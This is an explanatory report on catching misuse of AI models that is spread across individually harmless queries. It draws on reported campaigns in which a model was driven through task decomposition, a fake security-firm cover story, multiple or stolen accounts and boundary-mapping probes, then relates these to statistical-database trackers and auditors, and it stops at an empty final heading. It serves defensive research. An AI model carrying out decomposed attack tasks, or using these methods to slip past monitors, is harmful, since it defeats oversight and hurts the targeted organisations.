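# Detecting adversarial probing of AI systems spread across individually harmless queries

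## The problem: many harmless questions, one harmful purpose

Adversarial probing means using many queries to get something from a system that its operator would refuse to provide in response to a single query. Each query looks ordinary, and the harm comes from combining the answers. Companies that offer AI models to the public face this problem because anyone with an account can send a model thousands of requests, while the usual safeguards check those requests one conversation at a time. Computer scientists encountered the same problem in the 1970s with databases that gave out counts and averages about people but withheld individual records. They later designed auditors, which are procedures that evaluate each new question based on the questions already answered.

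In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a modern example of the problem, an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, gives the fullest account. The operators targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write software and run commands.

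The operators built a framework that split each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The framework also tracked the attack's progress and combined the results across sessions, so no single conversation had to contain the overall plan. Decomposition means splitting up a task in this way so that a model accepts the parts of something it would refuse as a whole. A campaign is all the queries that serve one adversarial goal, whatever accounts they come from.

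The operators combined decomposition with a cover story. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting started. Extracting data with stolen passwords hardly looks harmless, so that request presumably got through as much because of the cover story as because of the splitting. This limits what the case can prove about decomposition alone.

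It is not entirely clear how Anthropic caught the operation. The company writes only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and that its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The pace of the requests may have helped. At the peak there were thousands, often several a second, which Anthropic notes no human team could match. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic does not describe it that way, but it is hard to see how anyone could map thirty targets and an unknown number of accounts without doing so.

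### The guards around a deployed model

The innermost safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which works fairly well when the harm is visible in the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used Claude to build malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the actor broke the work into fragments and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

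A monitor is a classifier or second language model that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions for misuse. In the standard setup, the monitor reads the newest request and the conversation so far, but no earlier conversations, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system blocks the request if the score passes a threshold.

The outermost layer of defense applies to accounts. A provider can limit how many requests an account sends per hour, require proof of identity, and ban accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and human investigation. But a rate limit restricts honest heavy users as much as malicious ones, and a ban usually comes after the account has received some answers.

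A split task can get past even a good monitor because the evidence of its purpose is spread across several conversations. Suppose that many of a provider's customers are network engineers. On any day, some of them ask for help listing the machines on a network, others want to test a login, and others need a script that exports a table. These are all ordinary requests. If three accounts do these three things to the same organisation's servers in one afternoon, the combination is quite unusual, but nobody can notice it without comparing the three conversations.

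Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that belong to campaigns, and let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the probabilities that a conversation with text $x$ comes up in a campaign and in ordinary use. Then

$$P(\text{campaign}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_1(x)}{\pi\,p_1(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_0(x)}.$$

If the adversary's fragment reads just like an engineer's request, so that $p_1(x)=p_0(x)$, the right-hand side equals $\pi$. The conversation then provides no evidence about who sent it, and a better monitor would not help. The evidence is in the joint distribution of several conversations, which can differ sharply between adversaries and engineers even when each conversation alone has the same distribution for both.

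Brown and colleagues call standard monitors "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse, which is true when each fragment looks completely harmless on its own. Real fragments rarely do, and a standard monitor in the same paper still catches many campaigns. The number it catches depends on how many false alarms the provider will tolerate, so the results need both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

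Recall is the share of campaigns a monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. If ten campaigns are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations, and a monitor catches seven of the campaigns but also flags 150 of the harmless conversations, its recall is 7/10, or 70 per cent, and its false positive rate is 150/10,000, or 1.5 per cent. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both.

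The measured figures are close to these. Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks on cybersecurity exercises into ordinary traffic, with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. At a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent, the best standard monitor caught 55 per cent of campaigns. A stateful monitor, which also uses earlier interactions from the same user or other users, caught 65.8 per cent. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, that false positive rate produces about 400 false flags, more than the number of harmful conversations.

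These numbers are easy to misread because recall is measured per campaign and the false positive rate per conversation. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so a long campaign gives the monitor many chances. A monitor that flagged 2 per cent of all conversations at random would still catch $1-0.98^{40}\approx 55$ per cent of campaigns that ran to forty conversations. The comparison between the two monitors is still fair, since both had the same chances at the same false positive rate. But a recall of 55 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds that a monitor can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and an adversary who is denied one request out of forty may still get answers to the other thirty-nine.

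### What the adversary is after

The espionage group wanted work that Claude would have refused if asked to do all of it at once. This report calls this aim "assembling a forbidden answer", where the answer may be a text, a program or a finished intrusion. Anthropic found that people developing weapons software, including a cell in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, also split their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. Such campaigns have a natural end point, because the harm is done once the parts are combined. The parts also all come from one plan, which gives investigators a way to connect them.

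Copying a model's abilities is different because it need not involve any forbidden answers. A rival developer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. This method, called distillation, is common and legitimate, but without the owner's permission it is a form of model extraction, the reproduction of a model's behaviour from its answers to queries. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A single request to fix a program harms nobody. The harm comes from the number of answers and how the rival uses them, so a monitor that looks for dangerous subjects may find none.

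An adversary may also want to know what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. Boundary mapping means sending many queries to learn which requests a safeguard refuses and which it allows. Anthropic describes a test in which an AI developer without authorised access sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to try to get Claude to disclose its internal reasoning. The vast majority failed. The developer then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger distillation campaign. The developer also learned from each refusal what to leave out next time, so counting the blocked requests only as successes for the safeguard would overlook what the developer gained from them.

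Such maps can cover several companies' products. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### The statistical database

A statistical database answers questions about groups of records but must not reveal any single record. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, a July 1983 survey by Denning and Schlorer, gives the example of a hospital where doctors can open a patient's file but administrators can see only statistical summaries. *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, by Dwork and Yekhanin, also uses a hospital, which must provide figures for medical research but is legally required to leak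 nothing about any one patient's condition. Closing the database would satisfy the law but end the research. A company that sells access to an AI model has a similar problem, because a model that refused every request would be safe but have no value to customers.

An administrator asks a database how many of the twelve patients on a ward have HIV, and it returns three. The administrator then asks how many of the patients aged thirty or over have HIV, and it returns two. Each answer is a count over a group of patients. But if the administrator knows that only one patient on the ward is under thirty, subtracting the second count from the first shows that this patient has HIV.

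Each of the two questions is a query, a request for a statistic over some set of records, and the records it covers are its query set. Write $d_i=1$ if patient $i$ has the condition and $d_i=0$ if not. The answer to a query with query set $S$ is $a(S)=\sum_{i\in S} d_i$, and for a patient $j$ outside $S$

$$a(S\cup\{j\})-a(S)=d_j.$$

Inference means working out a protected value from permitted answers. Compromise occurs as soon as the answers a user has received make this possible, which on the ward happened with the second answer. The administrator also relied on outside knowledge, which the database had no record of.

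Refusing queries about very small groups is an unreliable defence. A rule against query sets of fewer than five patients would have let both questions through. Even when such a rule does block a query, attacks known as trackers can get round it by padding small groups with extra records. Denning and Schlorer class the rule as "memoryless" because it judges each query without regard to earlier ones. The standard monitor of an AI model is also memoryless in this sense, at least between conversations.

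An auditor keeps a history of queries and answers. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes its job as checking whether the answer to a new query, combined with the earlier answers, reveals something. An online auditor checks this before the database replies, so in the ward example it would answer the first query and refuse the second. An offline auditor checks the log afterwards and reports any compromise that has already occurred.

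Much of this carries over to deployed models, though some of the matching terms match badly.

| Statistical database | Deployed model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Capability | **Bad**: a record holds a definite value, while a capability comes in degrees |
| Query set | Prompt | **Bad**: two query sets overlap by a number one can count, two prompts only by someone's judgement |
| Refusal | Refusal | Good: both withhold an answer, and both can give something away |
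| User | Account | **Bad**: one adversary may hold thousands of accounts |
| Auditor | Stateful monitor | Partial: an auditor can calculate a compromise, a monitor has to estimate one |

The difference between a record and a capability weakens the analogy most. In the ward example, an auditor can prove that the second answer reveals the value of $d_j$, but a provider has no equation for determining when a series of answers about networks and passwords gives someone the ability to break into a hospital's computer systems.

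The difficulty of tracking queries by user or account predates AI. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, a textbook excerpt, lists cooperation between users as one way to defeat a rule that limits how far one user's queries may overlap. Providers of AI models also face the converse problem of one attacker using many accounts. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media on stolen access keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners. A monitor that sorts history by account would have split the campaign into many pieces and attributed each to an innocent customer.

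## How harmless queries combine to reveal a secret

A user can get around a rule that refuses only questions about very small groups by asking about everyone outside the group and subtracting the answer from the total for everyone, just as the administrator subtracted two counts on the hospital ward.

Query-set-size control, the name for rules of this kind, therefore needs a limit at each end. If the database has $n$ records and $|C|$ is the number of records in group $C$, it answers a query about $C$ only when

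$$k\le |C|\le n-k.$$

The upper limit, like the lower one, protects groups of fewer than $k$ records, since a group of more than $n-k$ records leaves out fewer than $k$. Designers usually make an exception for the total over all $n$ records. As Denning points out in the 1982 textbook *Cryptography and Data Security*, refusing that total would achieve little, because a user can compute it by adding the total for any permitted group to the total for everyone outside it.

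### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), show how to get around both limits. Their example is an invented university college with twelve employees and salaries listed in thousands of dollars.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
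| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

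Let $k=2$, so the database answers queries about groups of two to ten people. A user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to learn her salary. Nobody else fits that description. The database refuses a query about female computer science professors, which covers one record, and a query about everyone else, which covers eleven.

So the user splits the description into two parts, "woman" and "computer science professor". The women's salaries total 90, and the salaries of the women who are not computer science professors total 75. The database answers both queries because the groups have five and four members. The difference, 15, is Dodd's salary. The database will also give the two head counts, which confirm that the subtraction leaves only one person.

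In general, suppose that $C$ is a description that fits one person and that it consists of two parts, $A$ and $B$. The group $T=(A\text{ and not }B)$ is that person's individual tracker. Writing $q(C)$ for the total over group $C$, the user calculates

$$q(C)=q(A)-q(T).$$

Schlorer, who devised this tracker, used it with counts, which takes longer because the user has to guess the salary. The user asks how many employees are either in $T$ or are women earning 25. The answer is four, the same as for $T$ alone, so Dodd does not earn 25. When the user tries 15, the count rises to five, so Dodd earns 15.

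To build an individual tracker, the user has to know the target fairly well. If the user knew only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department, Irons would fit the description too, and the user would learn their combined salary of 18 but not what either earned. The user also needs a new tracker for each person.

A general tracker removes the second of these limitations. It is any group $T$ that satisfies

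$$2k\le |T|\le n-2k,$$

which in this example means any group of four to eight people. The seven men will do. The user first obtains the total over all records, $Q=q(T)+q(\text{not }T)=104+90=194$. For any group $C$ that is too small to ask about directly,

$$q(C)=q(C\text{ or }T)+q(C\text{ or not }T)-Q.$$

The two groups on the right-hand side together count the members of $C$ twice and everyone else once. Subtracting $Q$ removes one count of each person, which leaves the total for $C$. For Dodd, the first group is the men plus Dodd, whose salaries total 119. The second is the women, who already include her, and their salaries total 90. Her salary is therefore $119+90-194=15$.

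The database cannot refuse either query because of its size. Since $T$ has at least $2k$ members, so does the group "$C$ or $T$". This group has at most $(k-1)+(n-2k)$ members, which is one fewer than the upper limit of $n-k$. The same bounds hold for "$C$ or not $T$", because the number of people outside $T$ is also between $2k$ and $n-2k$. If $C$ is too large instead of too small, the user finds the total for everyone outside $C$ and subtracts it from $Q$.

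The user can now use the same tracker to find the salary of Adams, the only male computer science professor. The men plus Adams earn 104, since he is already one of them, and the women plus Adams earn 110, so his salary is $104+110-194=20$. The method works for every restricted group, including those partly inside $T$ and partly outside it. The user still has to know enough about Adams to describe him uniquely, or they couldn't link the salary to him.

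### Why size limits cannot stop them

Denning and colleagues prove that a database always has a general tracker if $n\ge 4k$ and the permitted descriptions can divide the records into at least $2k+1$ classes. To see why, take a sample of exactly $4k$ records with at least one from each class. The numbers of sampled records in the classes are then at least $2k+1$ positive whole numbers that add up to $4k$. Because the total is so small for that many numbers, some of them must be ones, and some selection of the numbers always adds up to exactly $2k$. Joining the selected classes with "or" gives a group with $2k$ members inside the sample and at most $n-4k$ outside it. Its size is therefore between $2k$ and $n-2k$, as a tracker requires.

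Some databases have no general tracker. Suppose $k=2$ and eight records fall into four classes, three with one member and one with five. A general tracker would have to cover exactly four records, and no combination of these classes does. But such a database has little variety, so it can answer few interesting questions. Denning and colleagues remark on the irony that the more diverse the people in a database are, the more useful it is for statistics and the more likely it is to have a tracker. In one medical database, Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records.

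Trackers are also easy to find. In the college, descriptions can tell all the employees apart except Cook and Knapp, who have the same sex, department, position and salary. The employees therefore fall into eleven classes, which can be combined into $2^{11}=2{,}048$ possible groups. Of these, 1,674 are general trackers because they have between four and eight members, so a user who picked a group at random would find a general tracker 82 per cent of the time. Schlorer calculated that this proportion often exceeds 99 per cent when all the values in each category are equally common.

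Real databases are less even than that, and in 1979 Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had studied them definitively. Denning's textbook reports later evidence from a search that Denning and Schlorer devised. The search starts with one group that is too small and another that is too large, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second until one of them is the right size. The number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable classes. In an experiment on a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

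The administrator could rule out general trackers by raising $k$ above $n/4$, but the database would then refuse about half of all possible group sizes, and other attacks would still work. With $k=4$, the college database answers only queries about four to eight people. The four members of the mathematics department earn 83 between them. Together with any female computer science professors, they earn 98, and the difference is again 15. The user needed only a permitted group that excluded Dodd and had room for one more person. Denning describes a general version of this attack that can work even when $k$ is close to $n/2$, and concludes that controls that restrict only query set size are "doomed to failure".

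*Inference Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, says that developers of modern privacy systems often do not know this research and repeat mistakes from the 1960s.

Besides checking the size of the group a query describes, a database can limit how specific the description may be. In a sample of 100 records from a medical database of more than 30,000, Schlorer needed at least four attributes to identify anyone, so Denning suggests that a limit of three might have prevented most compromises. The limit would also have blocked many harmless statistics. Denning and Schlorer found several rules of this kind quite useful, particularly in combination with added noise, but none could guarantee that the permitted answers were safe together. Rules that judge one query at a time can make an attack harder, but they cannot check whether a new answer would reveal a secret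 when combined with earlier ones.

### Limits on overlap and on the number of queries

Both totals in the first attack on Dodd's salary covered the same four women. With less overlap, the subtraction would have left several unknown salaries instead of one. This suggests that a database should compare each new query with the earlier ones and refuse it if they have too many records in common.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection such a rule gives. In their model, every query returns the sum of exactly $k$ values, so $k$ is now a fixed group size instead of a minimum. A fixed size prevents padding, but a user can still deduce individual values. Suppose $k=3$ and the user already knows that Adams earns 20. The total for Adams, Baker and Cook is 60, and the total for Dodd, Baker and Cook is 55. Dodd therefore earns 5 less than Adams, which is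 15.

The model adds a second restriction, that no two queries may share more than $r$ records. If the user knows $l$ of the values beforehand, the number of queries $t$ needed to work out another one satisfies

$$t\ge 1+\frac{k-(l+1)}{r}.$$

The proof uses the fact that each answer is a sum. The user can therefore isolate a new value only by adding weighted answers so that all the other unknown values cancel. Each query in this calculation covers $k$ records, of which at most $l+1$ can be the target or values the user already knows. The other records, at least $k-(l+1)$ of them, have to cancel, so each must also appear in another query. No other query shares more than $r$ records with this one, so the user needs at least $(k-(l+1))/r$ more queries.

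For sums over 100 values, with an overlap of at most one record and no prior knowledge, the bound is $1+99/1=100$ queries. A user who already knows 50 of the values may need only 50 queries. If queries may instead share up to ten records, the bound falls to 11.

Dobkin and colleagues also give an attack that works under the strictest overlap rule, $r=1$. It is easiest to follow with $k=3$. The attacker arranges six employees other than Grady in two rows of three, then adds Grady to every column.

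| | First column | Second column | Third column | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | Adams 20 | Baker 15 | Cook 25 | 60 |
| Second row | Dodd 15 | Engel 18 | Flynn 22 | 55 |
| Column total with Grady | 45 | 43 | 57 | |

The user asks for the two row totals and the three column totals. Each query covers three people, and no two queries share more than one person. The column totals add up to 145 and the row totals to 115. Both sums include each salary in the grid once, but the column sum also includes Grady's salary three times, so Grady's salary is $(145-115)/3=10$.

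For $k=100$, the grid has 99 rows of 100 records, which makes 9,901 records with the target. The user needs 99 row totals and 100 column totals, or 199 queries. So the smallest number of queries that can compromise a database of at least 9,901 records is between 100 and 199.

If the database has fewer than 5,050 records, compromise is impossible in this model, but only because the user runs out of permitted queries and has to stop the research. Each new query may share only one record with each earlier query. The first covers 100 records, the second must add at least 99 new ones, the third at least 98, and so on. The hundred queries needed for a compromise would therefore require at least $100+99+\dots+1=5{,}050$ different records. With 1,000 records, the user can make at most ten queries, because an eleventh would bring the number of different records to at least 1,045.

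A larger database could combine the overlap rule with a cap of 99 queries per user, which would prevent a user with no prior knowledge from calculating anyone's exact value from sums. This is a much stronger guarantee than any limit on group size can give, but it holds only under the proof's assumptions. A user who knows that salaries are never negative can learn from a single answer that Grady, Irons and Lord each earn at most 16, because their total is 16.

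The bound also does not apply to other statistics. Suppose the database gives medians too, and the user knows that no two of the people in question earn the same amount. The median salary of Lord, Dodd and Cook is 15, and so is the median for Grady, Dodd and Adams. Only Dodd is in both groups, so her salary must be 15. Denning, who describes this kind of attack, notes that it depends on the two groups sharing just one member, which the strict rule permits.

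The practical risk of the grid attack is unclear. The model lets users name the records they want, while real statistical databases usually accept only descriptions such as "female professors". To arrange 9,901 people in a grid, a user would have to know descriptions that single them out. Denning thinks that a database may therefore be safe from the attack in practice, especially if the user has to write the queries by hand. But in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), Adam and Wortmann judge that the number of queries required is no practical obstacle for typical group sizes and overlaps. The two views are compatible, since a computer program could easily send 199 queries but would still need the descriptions.

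Cooperating users, or one person with several accounts, can get around both the cap and the overlap rule. Three accounts with 99 queries each are more than enough for the 199-query attack. A single cap shared by all users would stop this, but honest researchers would soon use it up.

The overlap rule is also demanding to run because, as Adam and Wortmann point out, the database must keep a profile of each user and compare every new query with all of that user's earlier ones. But the rule's greatest drawback is that it blocks useful queries. Researchers routinely want figures for a whole population and for parts of it, such as all patients and those who received a certain treatment, and these groups necessarily overlap. After a query about the entire database, the rule would block most others. Denning and Schlorer conclude that the rule has "no practical interest".

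The rule refuses so much because the number of shared records is a poor measure of danger. The salary totals for all twelve employees and for the seven men share seven records, yet together they reveal only what the five women earn in total. The two queries that exposed Dodd shared only four. The database could permit the first pair and refuse the second only if it had an auditor that works out what the answers imply.

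## Auditors that remember, and refusals that leak

Such an auditor can work offline, on a log of past answers, or online, before the database replies. An online auditor can reuse the offline check by adding the new query and its true answer to the log, then refusing to answer if the log fails the check. This works for some kinds of query but not for others, because users can learn from the refusals.

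Auditing originally meant reading the logs by hand. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, replaced the human reader with Audit Expert, a program that audits queries for sums.

### Audit Expert

If three employees have salaries $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, every total the database gives out is an equation in these unknowns, and a user can add and subtract the equations. Audit Expert does the same without the totals. It stores each answered query as a row of a matrix with one column per employee, with a 1 for each employee in the query set and a 0 for everyone else.

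The user asks for $x_1+x_2$ and gets 120, then asks for $x_2+x_3$ and gets 160. The auditor simplifies the two rows by subtracting the lower one from the upper:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\longrightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The user could isolate one salary if a row had a single non-zero entry, but each row has two. The user knows that $x_3$ exceeds $x_1$ by 40 and that $x_2$ and $x_3$ add up to 160, but any value of $x_3$ still fits both facts.

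Now the user asks for $x_1+x_3$, which is 140. Before the database replies, the auditor tests the new row, (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the upper row of the simplified matrix leaves (0, 0, 2), and halving that gives (0, 0, 1), which isolates $x_3$. If the user had the answer, the same steps on the totals would give $x_3=(140+40)/2=90$, and therefore $x_1=50$ and $x_2=70$, so Audit Expert refuses the query. The strictest overlap rule would have allowed it, because no two of these queries share more than one person.

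This check catches everything a user could find by adding and subtracting totals. Once the auditor has fully simplified the matrix, each row has a leading 1 in a column where all the other rows have 0. If a user combines rows, each row's multiplier therefore appears in its leading column. A combination that isolates one person has only one non-zero entry, so it can use only one row, and that row must already isolate the person.

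Audit Expert can also tell safe pairs of queries from unsafe ones where counting shared records could not. In the college with twelve employees, it answers the queries about everyone and about the seven men, because their rows reduce to one row for the men and one for the women. The row for all the women differs from the row for the women who are not computer science professors only at Dodd, so it refuses whichever of these queries comes later. In the grid attack on Grady's salary, it answers the first four totals and refuses the fifth.

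But the auditor will answer a query about two people. If the user is one of them, the answer reveals the other person's salary. Adam and Wortmann rate the method's robustness as very low for this reason. To prevent this, the administrator can add what a user already knows to the matrix as an extra row. With (1, 0, 0) in the matrix, the auditor would refuse the query $x_1+x_2$ because it would isolate $x_2$. But the administrator has to know what the user knows, which is hard for one user and harder if several pool their answers.

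### Cost, order and change

The matrix stays small however long the log gets, because a query that combines earlier ones adds no row, and a matrix with $n$ columns can have at most $n$ independent rows. This is how Chin and Ozsoyoglu fit an unlimited history into finite storage. According to Li, Wang and colleagues in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, checking a new query takes at most on the order of $n^2$ steps, and checking a set of $m$ queries takes at most on the order of $mn^2$.

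For a database of 10,000 records, $n^2$ is a hundred million steps, which a computer can now do quickly. For a million records it is a trillion. In *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003) considered the method impractical for business analysis systems, whose users expect large sums within seconds. They gave the running time as $mn$ steps per query, where $m$ is the number of queries answered so far. This matches $n^2$ once the matrix holds about $n$ rows.

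Some restricted queries take much less computation to audit. Suppose the database lists its records in order of age and answers only sums over consecutive records. Adam and Wortmann report that Chin and colleagues reduced the check to about $n$ steps in this case, as long as there are fewer than $n$ queries. Let $P_i$ be the total for the first $i$ records, so that the sum from record $a$ to record $b$ is $P_b-P_{a-1}$. If each running total, including $P_0=0$, is a dot and each answered query is a line between two dots, the user can work out $x_i$ if and only if a path of lines connects dot $i-1$ to dot $i$. The auditor therefore only has to keep track of which dots are connected.

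A more awkward problem is that the auditor answers safe queries in the order they arrive, so early answers can rule out later ones. Suppose that users of the college database can query any group of employees, and start by asking for the combined salaries of pairs, each made up of one man and one woman. Eleven well-chosen pairs fill the matrix as far as safety permits. After that, Audit Expert can answer a query only if the group has equal numbers of men and women, which is true of 791 of the 4,095 possible groups. It would even refuse to give the total for all twelve employees, which most people would call harmless, because combining that total with the earlier answers would reveal every salary.

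The administrator would prefer to save the safe answers for the most useful questions. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that giving users as much information as possible without compromising the database is an NP-complete problem, so a method that is always fast is unlikely. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* recommends using Audit Expert in a static mode, in which the administrator decides in advance which queries the database will answer. This takes much less time and storage, so it also suits large databases, but researchers can't ask whatever occurs to them.

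Audit Expert also assumes that nobody joins or leaves. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, show that deleting a leaver's column can cause both false alarms and missed disclosures. Suppose the database has answered $x_1+x_2=120$ and then employee 1 leaves. Without the first column, the row seems to isolate $x_2$, which would be a false alarm because the user knows only the sum. Suppose instead that the database had given 210 as the total for all three employees. After employee 1 leaves, the shortened row covers employees 2 and 3, so the auditor treats a query about those two as a repetition and lets the database answer 160. The user subtracts this from 210 and learns that employee 1 earned 50.

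The auditor therefore has to keep data on people who have left the database. If it keeps every leaver's column forever, a small database with high turnover produces an enormous matrix. Shieh and Lin keep a leaver's column only until everyone connected to that person through shared queries, directly or through a chain, has also left. No future query can then use the old answers, so the auditor can delete the whole block. They also save space by giving a single column to people whom users have always queried together.

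### Yes-or-no values and values with limits

Audit Expert treats each secret as a number that could be anything. On a hospital ward, where a patient either has a condition or does not, this assumption is dangerous. Let $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ be 1 for patients who have the condition and 0 for those who don't. Shmatikov gives three counts:

$$x+y+w=1,\qquad y+z=1,\qquad x+z=1.$$

The last two show that $x=y$, which turns the first into $2x+w=1$. If the values could be any real numbers, many pairs would satisfy this, such as $x=0.3$ and $w=0.4$, and Audit Expert would find nothing wrong. But each patient's value must be 0 or 1, and $x=1$ would make $w$ equal to $-1$. The three counts therefore reveal all four diagnoses, $x=y=0$ and $w=z=1$.

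An auditor for such data has to check which combinations of zeros and ones fit all the answers, and with $n$ patients there are $2^n$ combinations. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) showed that deciding whether a set of sums reveals any value is coNP-complete, so probably no auditor can do it efficiently in every case. One could only if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

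*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short proof based on one such puzzle. The puzzle is to set each variable in a list of triples to 0 or 1 so that every triple contains exactly one 1. A variant of the proof uses only answers that a real database could give. The database has a record with the value 0 for each variable, and one more record, $u$, with the value 1. For every triple, a user asks for the sum of its three records and $u$, and each answer is 1.

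The user can deduce that $u$ is 1 exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If $u$ were 0, every triple would have to add up to 1 without it, and the records would form a solution. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, $u$ could be 0, so its value remains secret. An auditor that could always determine whether $u$ was safe could therefore also determine whether the puzzle had a solution.

This result applies to the worst case. Li and colleagues point out that there are practical methods for problems of this type, so an auditor may cope well with the logs it processes in practice, but an administrator can't count on that. If the auditor runs out of time, it has to answer or refuse the query without knowing whether it is safe.

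Answers about ordinary numbers can also leak information if the numbers have limits. In an example from Li and colleagues, car models A and C sell 200 units between them, while A and B sell 4,200. Audit Expert allows both answers because they don't reveal any model's exact sales. But sales cannot be negative, so A sold at most 200 and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200, a range probably narrow enough for a competitor to use.

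For each secret, their proposed auditor calculates the lowest and highest values that fit all the answers and limits, and reports a compromise if the two are closer than a chosen tolerance. When the secrets are real numbers, this means solving two optimisation problems for every record. That is feasible in principle, but with the algorithm they chose the time grows as $mn^{5.5}$, compared with $mn^2$ for Audit Expert. At a thousand records, the extra factor of $n^{3.5}$ is about thirty billion. When the secrets are whole numbers, the problem is NP-hard because it includes the yes-or-no case.

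Jonsson and Krokhin found that detecting partial leaks can be computationally harder than detecting complete ones. For some kinds of query on an attribute with three possible values, an auditor can efficiently tell whether the answers narrow it to one value, but deciding whether they narrow it to at most two is coNP-complete.

### Where auditing stays easy

Kleinberg and colleagues also found cases that an auditor can handle. One is a sum of yes-or-no values over a range in one dimension, such as all patients between 40 and 60. Li and colleagues extend this to whole numbers. They explain that when every query covers consecutive records, the lowest and highest possible values are always whole numbers, so the easier method for real numbers gives the right answer. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the yes-or-no problem is NP-hard once the ranges cover two dimensions, such as age and income.

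Their approximate auditor handles other sums of yes-or-no values. It protects every secret but may refuse queries that are safe to answer. Shmatikov gives the theorem behind this approach. Suppose every patient with the condition has a partner without it, and the two always appear in the same queries. Swapping their diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so no user can tell which of them is ill. An auditor can check for such pairs quickly, but a set of queries can be safe without them.

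For queries that ask for the largest value in a group, Kleinberg and colleagues found an exact rule. Suppose the highest salary among Cook and Baker is 25, and the highest among Baker and Grady is 15. Each answer puts a ceiling on everyone in its group, and a person's own ceiling is the lowest of these. In symbols, if query $p$ covers the group $S_p$ and returns $M_p$, the ceiling for person $i$ is

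$$m_i=\min\{M_p : i\in S_p\}.$$

Cook's ceiling is 25, and Baker and Grady each have a ceiling of 15. Someone in every group must earn exactly the amount in the answer, and only people whose ceiling equals that amount can. Baker cannot earn 25, so Cook does. Either Baker or Grady earns 15, but the user can't tell which. So the answers reveal a value exactly when some query has only one person whose ceiling matches its answer. An auditor can find the ceilings in one pass through the log and check the groups in another.

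Auditors can efficiently handle queries for sums alone or maximums alone over real numbers. But Xiong's *Statistical Databases* reports a theorem that no efficient auditor exists for a mixture of the two unless P = NP.

Most databases let users write queries in SQL, the standard database language, which can return individual records as well as totals. The secret may be the link between a name and a disease. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, start from a forbidden view, a part of the database that should have stayed confidential, and ask whether a batch of answered queries is suspicious with respect to it. They compare several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in the disclosures they can detect and how hard they are to check.

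One of these definitions, "weak syntactic suspiciousness", allows an efficient auditor for a large class of conjunctive queries, which join their conditions with "and". With a suitable set of forbidden views, the auditor can detect when a batch of queries has linked individuals to their private attributes, and can also check queries as they arrive. This efficiency comes from the definition Motwani and colleagues chose, so it doesn't contradict the hardness results for sums. An administrator who uses their auditor also has to accept their definition of a leak.

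### What a refusal gives away

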